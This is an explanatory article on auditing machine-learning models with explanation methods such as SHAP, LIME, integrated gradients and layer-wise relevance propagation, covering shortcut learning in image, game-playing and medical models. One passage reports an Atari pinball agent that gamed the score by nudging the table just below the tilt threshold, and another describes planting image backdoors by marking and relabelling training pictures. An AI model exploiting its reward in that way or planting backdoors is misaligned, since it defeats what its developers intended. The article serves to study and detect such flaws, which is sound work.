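# Using Explanations to Audit Models and Learn About Their Data

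## What explanations report and what accuracy scores leave out

Explanation methods describe what a machine-learning model's predictions depend on. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a chest scan or a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as a diagnosis or a probability of default. A large model contains millions or billions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them why the model classified a particular scan as "ill". An explanation is the output of one of these methods, such as a list of the words that counted towards classifying an email as spam, or a picture of the pixels that most affected a prediction. Researchers call the field interpretable machine learning or explainable AI.

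Engineers, doctors and regulators use explanations to audit a model, which means checking whether it reaches its answers in a way they would accept. Scientists use them to learn about the data, hoping that a model that predicts well has picked up a pattern nobody had noticed. Accuracy, the standard measure of a model, does not show how the model reaches its answers or which patterns it has picked up.

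### Two models with the same score

Developers usually split their examples at random, fit the model to one part and test it on the other. Held-out accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right. It is a good way to catch a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But because the split is random, the test examples have the same quirks as the training examples.

In an invented example, Hospital A has a large collection of scans, half of them from patients with a certain disease. The sign that radiologists look for is present in 90% of the ill patients' scans and absent from 90% of the healthy patients' scans, so it matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. A small tag that one of the scanners prints in the corner also matches the diagnosis in 90% of the scans, because of how the hospital assigns patients to scanners. One model outputs "ill" whenever the sign is present,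 and another does so whenever the tag is present. Both score 90% on held-out scans.

A larger test set from hospital A would only measure the two models' 90% accuracy more precisely. The models give different answers for some patients. If the sign and the tag are wrong independently of each other, the models disagree on 18% of the images, but each is right on half of those, so their overall accuracy is the same. At hospital B, the sign works as before, but the tag is unrelated to the diagnosis and matches it in 50% of the images. The sign-reading model still scores 90% there, while the tag-reading model falls to 50%.

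*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. The paper also describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing the network on more pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

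Accuracy on held-out data can favour the model that does worse on new kinds of data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They trained one on the original posts and the other on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of the words they expected to be useless elsewhere. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a set of 819 web pages about each subject (57.3% against 69.0%). An explanation of one of its predictions showed why. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a leftover from message headers that occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

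### Shortcuts and confounders

The scanner tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label (the correct answer attached to each example) in the collected data but not where people will use the model. Shortcuts are also called Clever Hans strategies, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the idea formally. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides in the training data, but not in deployment. In the hospital example, the sign is the core part and the tag is the spurious part. At hospital A, a patient with the sign has a 90% chance of being ill, and a patient with both the sign and the tag has a chance of nearly 99%. At hospital B, a patient with the sign has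 a 90% chance with or without the tag.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep shortcuts out, because it adjusts the model until the average error on the examples is low, and the model can use any feature that lowers the error. In an example from the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. The survey also says that models tend to use the shortcut when it is less noisy than the intended feature. If the sign at hospital A matched the diagnosis in only 85% of the images, a model trained for accuracy would be most accurate if it relied on the tag. More data of the same kind doesn't help much, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

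A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the label, which makes them correlate. Suppose that older patients at hospital A go to a ward whose scanner prints the tag, and that the disease becomes more common with age. Age then makes the tag correlate with the diagnosis, although neither affects the other. "Confounder" and "shortcut" are not synonyms. If hospital B ran its wards in the same way, the tag would be a usable predictor there too, still without any causal connection to the disease.

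### Methods that score each feature

Before anyone tried the tag-reading model at hospital B, an explanation could have shown that it relied on the tag. The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. For an image, software can draw these scores as a heatmap, which highlights the important pixels.

Shapley values are the attribution with the most theory behind them. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing attribution methods into this framework and called the result SHAP. The features are the players. The payoff v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known and the others vary as they do in some background data. If N is the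 set of all d features, feature i gets the score

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factorials look worse than they are. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, each weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering. So one can put the features in random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the average output moves when i comes in. The Shapley value is the mean of that movement over all orderings.

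The sum is short for the tag-reading model. Suppose the model outputs 1 if the tag is present and 0 otherwise, the sign and the tag each appear independently in half of the background data, and an image has both.

- With nothing known, the average output is 0.5.
- With only the sign known, it is still 0.5.
- With only the tag known, or with both known, it is 1.

Adding the tag raises the output by 0.5 whether it comes before or after the sign, and adding the sign changes nothing in either order. Averaged over the two orders, the tag therefore gets a score of +0.5 and the sign gets 0. These scores and the starting value of 0.5 add up to the output of 1.

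Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of v, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. An exact calculation needs the value of v for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible in general beyond about 20 features, so software mostly estimates the scores from a sample.

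Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input. To explain a classifier's output for a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, using only a few of the words and counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights in that formula are the explanation. For images, the method greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The tag-reading model outputs 1 for every copy that has the tag and 0 for every copy without it, so the tag gets a weight of 1 and the sign gets 0, apart from any shrinkage in the fitting. The Shapley value was 0.5 because it compared the image with an average one, whereas LIME compares it with versions that lack the tag. LIME can't explain behaviour that depends on something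 its words or patches can't represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of patches would explain.

Integrated gradients use the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope at the input itself can mislead, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a tiny network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, and the input would get no credit for an output that it produced. Their method therefore starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the slopes along the way:

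IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the tiny network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 over a distance of 2, so the input gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. They depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of one half, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct because they measure changes from different baselines.

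Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the model's output. In the basic version, each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one neighbour and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the pixel scores sum to the model's output. Bach and colleagues note that keeping the total constant does not determine the scores uniquely or make them meaningful. For example, the scores could all have the same sign as the prediction and still sum correctly, but then no pixel could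 count as evidence against the prediction.

### Explanations of other kinds

A glass-box model needs no separate scoring method, because people can read its fitted function directly. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe one that adds up a separate curve for each feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted average of the label, g is a fixed rescaling and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ can be plotted as a curve showing how much the feature contributes to the prediction at each of its values. The training procedure adjusts one feature's curve at a time in very small steps, and it can add terms for pairs of features. Such models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this one scored 0.851 at predicting which telecom customers would leave and 0.975 at spotting credit fraud, against 0.85 and 0.981 for XGBoost,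 a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model it explains. It is always in question with LIME, but not here, because the curves are the model.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that changes the prediction. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that an income a few thousand pounds higher would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the input values least, which requires deciding how to measure distance between inputs. Several counterfactuals are often more useful than just the nearest one, because the applicant may be able to act on one and not another. Finding counterfactuals requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. For the tag-reading model, the search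 is trivial because removing the tag changes the prediction from "ill" to "healthy".

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study the inside of a network, where single neurons rarely have a single meaning. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activity of one layer, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many entries at once. Ideally each entry, or feature, ends up with one meaning, which researchers try to identify by looking at the inputs that make it active. They can then switch a feature off or turn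 it up and see how the output changes.

### Three claims and their checks

Someone who sees +0.5 next to "scanner tag" may draw a conclusion about the model, the data or the world. People often treat these as the same conclusion, but each needs its own check.

| Claim about | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | This model's output depends on the tag. | Erase the tag, leave the rest of the image alone, and see whether the output changes. |
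| The data | At hospital A, the tag goes with the diagnosis. | Count how often they match, in fresh images from hospital A. |
| The world | Patients with the tag are likelier to be ill, wherever they are. | Count again at other hospitals. For a claim about causes, change the supposed cause and observe the patients. |

An intervention test checks the model by changing a feature on purpose and observing what follows. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, ran one after heatmaps suggested that a classifier was recognising horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with altered pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. A realistic edit is therefore better evidence than covering the feature with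 a black rectangle.

A feature's score in an explanation does not reliably show whether the feature is related to the label in the data. The sign gets a score of 0 from the tag-reading model because the model does not use it, even though the sign is exactly as informative as the tag at hospital A. A high score does not prove a link with the label, because a good model may also use a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that helps to cancel noise in another feature.

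*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that some of this depends on how the attribution fills in the unknown features. One option is to let them vary independently of the known features, as in the calculation above, so that only features the model uses can get credit. The other is to let them vary as they do in the data once the known features are given, which spreads credit to correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and the second option gave body mass index a share of the credit anyway. They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For loan applicants who wanted a lower predicted risk of default, the first option was a much better guide to what to change. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response to a drug, the second option recovered more of the 40.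 Their argument seems right to me, though the gene result comes from a drug response that they simulated themselves.

Claims about the world are the hardest to justify. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the auditor, who already knows what a good answer looks like and is suspicious of the model, from the scientist, who hopes to learn from the model and so has to trust it. They want several rounds of auditing before any scientific conclusion. With the usual squared-error training, the best possible model returns the average label for each combination of features. They say scientists can use such a model to answer a question if the answer follows from those averages and knowledge of how the features are distributed.

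In their worked example, the researchers studied how school pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. A neural network using all the pupils' recorded attributes had a test error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. The researchers averaged the network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade and drew confidence bands around the resulting curve. The bands were narrow for grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and wide outside that range, where there were few pupils. The bands rely on the untestable assumption that the training method finds the right answer on average.

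Even a curve with tight bands describes only an association among pupils like those in the data. Without further assumptions, it does not show whether better teaching in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades. Finding that out would require changing the teaching in some schools and comparing the results.

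## Case audits of image and game-playing models

A case audit uses explanations to look for shortcuts in one trained model, then tests each suspected shortcut by changing the input. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag comes from an audit that Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. They examined two image classifiers and a set of networks that play video games. The models scored well, but several did so in ways nobody had intended.

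### A source tag on horse pictures

Both classifiers identified objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare vision systems. Each photograph is labelled with the objects in it, from 20 classes such as boats, cats and sofas. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures patterns of light and dark in small patches across the picture, summarises the measurements for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC.

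The network scored 72.1 out of 100 overall on average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 60.0. But on horses they were almost level, with 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher-vector classifier.

Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different heatmaps for the network and the Fisher-vector classifier. The network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider. On some horse pictures, most of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance lay in the lower left corner, on a line of small print naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had this tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Nobody had noticed the tag, although the benchmark was almost ten years old.

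Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The second edit is better evidence, because an unfamiliar edit might make a classifier miss a horse but is unlikely to make it mistake a car for one. Across the whole test set, the Fisher-vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it, while the network recognised about the same share in both.

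*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), which adds a certainty measure to heatmaps, also found high relevance on the watermark in a horse picture from this collection. A 2026 experiment with watermarks casts doubt on what such heatmaps show, but the cut-and-paste results don't depend on heatmaps.

The Fisher-vector classifier relied on surroundings for other classes too. It recognised boats by the water in the lower half of the picture, and parts of a boat that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". To measure this reliance, the researchers divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was much higher for the Fisher-vector classifier than for the network in most classes.

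They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the older classifier summarises parts of the picture separately, so it can easily pick up a feature that always appears in the same place. Second, the network had already been trained on ImageNet classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it started with features that respond to the animals themselves.

### Sorting the heatmaps

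Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, which is slow work, and a person who looks at a few dozen out of thousands can easily miss a rare pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that people only have to look at some examples from each. It works in five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a class, such as all the horse pictures.
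2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size. For PASCAL VOC this was 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Work out from the links how many separate groups there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at pictures and heatmaps from the groups that stand out.

The fourth step, spectral clustering, uses some linear algebra. Let W be a matrix with a 1 wherever two heatmaps share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The matrix

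L = D − W

has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for every group that has no links to the rest. For example, six heatmaps that form two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them. With one link between the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one of them is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still comes after the second eigenvalue and still points to two groups. Such a jump is an eigengap. The researchers used a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

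For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The pictures in the four groups showed four ways of recognising a horse:

- by the horse and its rider
- by the source tag in upright pictures
- by the source tag in wide pictures
- by wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport

The tag accounts for two groups, presumably because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same square puts it in different places. The network's horse heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group when the researchers clustered them without heatmaps, so sorting the pictures by appearance would not have exposed the tag. When the researchers ranked all 20 classes by how well the Fisher-vector heatmaps separated, "horse" came first and "boat" second.

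The network also did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but its heatmaps had no relevance on the hurdles. The relevance was on the horses, which often face the camera in mid-jump in these pictures, and on the riders' knees. Comparing scores alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking that the network used the hurdles. Only the heatmaps support the conclusion that it did not, and removing the hurdles from the pictures would be a way to check it.

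### Blue borders around aeroplanes

The network had its own shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. SpRAy flagged the class "aeroplane", which had unusually large gaps between its eigenvalues. In one small group of aeroplane images, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges.

The cause was how the pictures were prepared. The network accepts only square input, so the software shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the empty space by repeating the edge pixels. For a photograph of a plane in flight, this produces smooth blue bands above and below. The original photographs don't have these bands, so even someone who had checked the whole collection would not have found them.

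To test the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the borders in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", with random noise lowering it most and plain sky blue least. Unfamiliar borders alone might explain those drops, but on pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score. The effect was larger in about 3,800 wide pictures, which have borders above and below, than in about 900 upright ones, which have them at the sides.

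The network still recognised most aeroplanes mainly by their bodies. The researchers expect the shortcut to cause trouble if someone connects the network to a camera pointed at the sky, since it could report many planes that aren't there.

### Agents that play Atari games

The game-playing networks learned through reinforcement learning, without labelled examples. Each network, or agent, chose actions in a game, and training made actions that led to more points more likely. The agents received the last four frames of an Atari game as input, and a heatmap showed which pixels mattered for the next action.

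In Video Pinball, the agent outscored human players without using the flippers, the two levers that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. It steered the ball only by nudging the table. It first moved the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. It then bounced the ball back and forth through another passage at the top left, collecting points each time. Its heatmaps showed relevance on the ball, the passages and the icons that count the four passes, but none on the flippers.

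Anyone can confirm this by watching the agent play, so the finding does not depend on trusting the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the heatmaps made it much quicker to find, because they needed only one game. They also point out that a real pinball machine would register a "tilt" after a few strong shoves and end the turn. The Atari version has a tilt rule too, but the agent stayed just below its threshold. Whether the strategy is a flaw depends on what the agent is for. It is excellent for scoring points in this program, but it would stop working if an update made the rule stricter.

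In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. The researchers saved the agent at 200 stages of training and computed heatmaps for the same game frames each time. They compared each object's relevance with that of an average patch of screen of the same size. Over six training runs, the ball became important first and the paddle a little later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after about 40 stages and levelled off after about 80.

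Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by how steeply the output changes with that pixel. When the measurement was repeated with this method, it showed no relevance on the tunnel at any stage, although the agents were digging tunnels. An auditor who had used only sensitivity analysis would have missed the change in strategy.

The Breakout agent also had a weakness that did not show in its score. If it lost the ball late in a game while the paddle was far to one side, it kept choosing "right" and never pressed the button for a new ball. In normal play, one action in ten was random, and eventually a random action restarted the game. When the researchers turned off the random actions, the game stalled.

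### From 20 classes to 1,000

People can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to data of that size.

The researchers first tested whether a simpler existing technique would be enough, one that looks for outliers in a network's internal activity without using heatmaps. It was designed to find backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a small mark to training pictures from many classes and relabelling them all as one class. The researchers added a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels to a collection of small photographs in two ways. For the backdoor, they marked 10% of all pictures and relabelled them "airplane". For the shortcut, they marked 25% of the real airplane pictures and left the labels alone. On a scale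 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the technique scored 1.0 at detecting the backdoor pictures and barely more than 0.5 for the shortcut pictures.

They reason that a relabelled picture of a frog, for example, stands out because the patch is all it has in common with airplanes. A real airplane with a patch also has wings and a fuselage, so the model's internal activity looks much as it does for any other airplane. The experiment explains why they turned to heatmaps, but it doesn't show that SpRAy would have found these pictures.

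For ImageNet, they gave each class a score for how cleanly its heatmaps separated into groups. The score compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, and averages the result over several ways of forming the groups. People then inspected the classes with high scores. The model was VGG16, a widely used image network, and the inspection turned up a variety of suspects:

| ImageNet class | What the pictures in a suspicious group shared |
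|---|---|
| Laptop | Nearly the same computer-generated laptop, seen from the same angle on a white background |
| Garbage truck | A watermark |
| Carton | A watermark in Chinese characters in the centre, and another in Latin letters at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |

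A well-separated group is not necessarily a shortcut. For swimming trunks, the two groups that contributed most to the score were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the group of upper bodies came third. Separation was clearest for laptops when the researchers read the relevance at the level of pixels, and for swimming trunks when they read it several layers into the network.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious feature. Among the others, the score was almost no help in finding such features, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained them. The researchers judged what was suspicious from the class descriptions and their own view of the pictures. The check therefore measures how well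 the ranking agrees with their judgement, which is a weaker test than editing a watermark out of a thousand pictures and recording what the network does.

### Models that learn without labels

The classifiers so far all learned from labelled pictures, but models trained without labels can also be right for the wrong reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) tested models that learn what normal pictures look like and flag any that differ, for example because a product has a scratch. People had marked the abnormal pixels in these pictures, so a model was right for the wrong reason if it flagged an abnormal picture but its relevance was somewhere else. Every model in the study did this in at least some cases. The models made different mistakes, so combining several of them reduced the effect and improved the results.

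*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) extended the search for shortcuts to the models behind many current AI systems. Developers train one large model on unlabelled data to turn pictures into summaries, and others then build classifiers on those summaries. Using explanation techniques based on layer-wise relevance propagation, the researchers found that shortcuts were widespread in these models too. This is a problem for anyone who audits only the final classifier. A hospital might train its own small classifier on clean data and still inherit a shortcut from the large model underneath.

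### When the affected pictures are rare

The tag appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, which gave SpRAy many similar heatmaps to group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it under harder conditions. They used five collections of pictures, each with a known shortcut:

- **Squares.** The task is to tell whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
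- **Smiling.** The task is to tell whether a person is smiling, and the shortcut is how bold a watermark is.
- **Blond.** The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17.** The task is to find cancer in microscope pictures of tissue, and the shortcut is a tint that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles.** The task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow, and the shortcut is its size.

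Every collection except Follicles, which was too small, had two versions, making nine datasets. Each of the eight artificial versions had 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the pictures in each class, leaving ten exceptions per class, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. In the asymmetric versions, only one class had such a rare group, and the shortcut gave the right answer for half the pictures in the other class.

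Models trained in the ordinary way scored well on data like their training data. On the symmetric version of Squares, the model got 97.5% of the validation pictures right. But on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of square and background, it got 51.1% right overall and 1.8% in the worst of the four groups.

The researchers then used SpRAy to find out which pictures had which value of the shortcut. It worked almost perfectly on Squares. In one class, all ten pictures it put in the rare group belonged there, and in the other, nine of 11 did. On the symmetric version of Smiling, only six of the 30 pictures it put in one rare group belonged there, and seven of 12 did in the other. The researchers got no usable groups from either version of Blond. They judged the groups good enough to use for five of the nine datasets.

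Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted each heatmap as a point and drew the group boundaries by hand. They also tried many settings, including which network layer to take the relevance from. Since they knew which shortcut they were looking for, they could tell when a setting had worked. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same groups.

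The watermark task differed from the one in the 2019 audit, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every picture in Smiling had a watermark and only its boldness varied. The exceptions in Smiling made up 2% of a class.

Some of the failures may have been discoveries of features the models really used, but the researchers had no labels to check this. In Camelyon17, SpRAy separated out images with a black bar across part of them, which happened to occur in only one class. In Blond, it often sorted people by background colour.

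### Repairing the models

The same study compared five ways to repair a model once an audit has found a shortcut. The authors class two of them as methods that do not use explanations:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole model and gives more weight to groups on which it has done badly.

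The other three use tools from explanation research:

- **P-ClArC**, which Anders and colleagues introduced, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the model during further training if its output changes along it.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** generates counterfactual pictures, which change the model's answer, and shows them to a teacher. If a picture changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" merely by making the watermark bolder, the teacher rejects the new answer. The picture then goes into the training data with the label "not smiling".

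All the methods except CFKD need to know which group each picture belongs to. The researchers ran the other four methods once with the true groups and once with SpRAy's groups, where these were usable. Each result is the mean accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, and the table averages these results over datasets.

| Repair | All nine datasets, true groups | Five datasets, true groups | Same five, groups from SpRAy |
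|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (needs no groups) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The methods from explanation research did better on average, and CFKD had the best result on six of the nine datasets. But on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, while DFR raised it to 81.8%. The researchers examined the counterfactual images but could not tell why CFKD had failed. A repair can also do harm if it relies on poor groups. With the groups from SpRAy, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

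The ranking warrants caution. Both authors also worked on *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), a paper in favour of CFKD, so they ranked their own method first. A second model, trained on balanced data, replaced the human expert as CFKD's teacher, and few people with a biased dataset have such a model. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures for the last layer, where its inventors recommend fresh data. In most datasets, the validation set contained only two pictures from each rare group, so the choice between a method's settings was partly luck.

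The table also gives only limited evidence about heatmaps. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC needed no heatmaps when they received the true groups. Only the last column includes the step of using an explanation to find the affected pictures, and there the advantage of these two methods over Group DRO shrinks from about 7 or 8 points to about 4 or 6.

### Flaws that an audit can miss

The tests with the source tag establish that one classifier relied on the tag, but they don't show how many other shortcuts that classifier had or how often the same procedure would miss one. To estimate that miss rate, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know.

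Anders and colleagues began with a small test on ten networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit and left all other images white. After training, they coloured every validation image to see whether the network mistook other digits for that one. Networks that had clearly learned to use the colour mostly showed two well-separated groups of heatmaps. The network trained with coloured 8s was an exception. It had a fairly strong tendency to classify any coloured digit as an 8, but its separation score was close to zero, so an auditor who relied on the score would have missed the problem.

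Some shortcuts are hard to see in any heatmap, because a heatmap can only mark places in a picture. Bender and colleagues list a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position, its sensitivity to a picture's overall colour, and its use of something's absence. If a network classifies every picture without a watermark as "healthy", there are no watermark pixels to highlight. Counterfactual pictures can reveal such shortcuts by adding a watermark or changing the tint of the whole image, but someone still has to recognise what has changed. Nobody knows how many shortcuts ImageNet contains, so the list of watermarks, mannequins and laptops doesn't show how many SpRAy missed.

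## Case audits of medical and commercial models

A medical model can learn a pattern that is true of the patients' records but makes the model dangerous to use. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s US project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors would use the predictions to decide which patients to admit to hospital (those at high risk) and which to treat at home (those at low risk).

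### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, because they had noticed that another model, made up of readable rules, had a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

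Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained where the rule came from in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose that without intensive care, 20% of asthma patients and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care cuts the asthma patients' risk to 5%. If all the asthma patients receive it, the records show a death rate of 5% for them and 10% for everyone else. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients. But if a hospital uses that prediction to decide whom to send home, it sends home the asthma patients, whose risk without intensive care is 20%.

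The low risk was therefore true of the data but wrong for the doctors' purpose. They needed to know what would happen to a patient without hospital care, and the records showed what had happened to patients who received it. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the error, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Testing the model at another hospital wouldn't help either if asthma patients went to intensive care there too.

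The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as leaving out that feature. They shelved the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, leading the networks to rate them as low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

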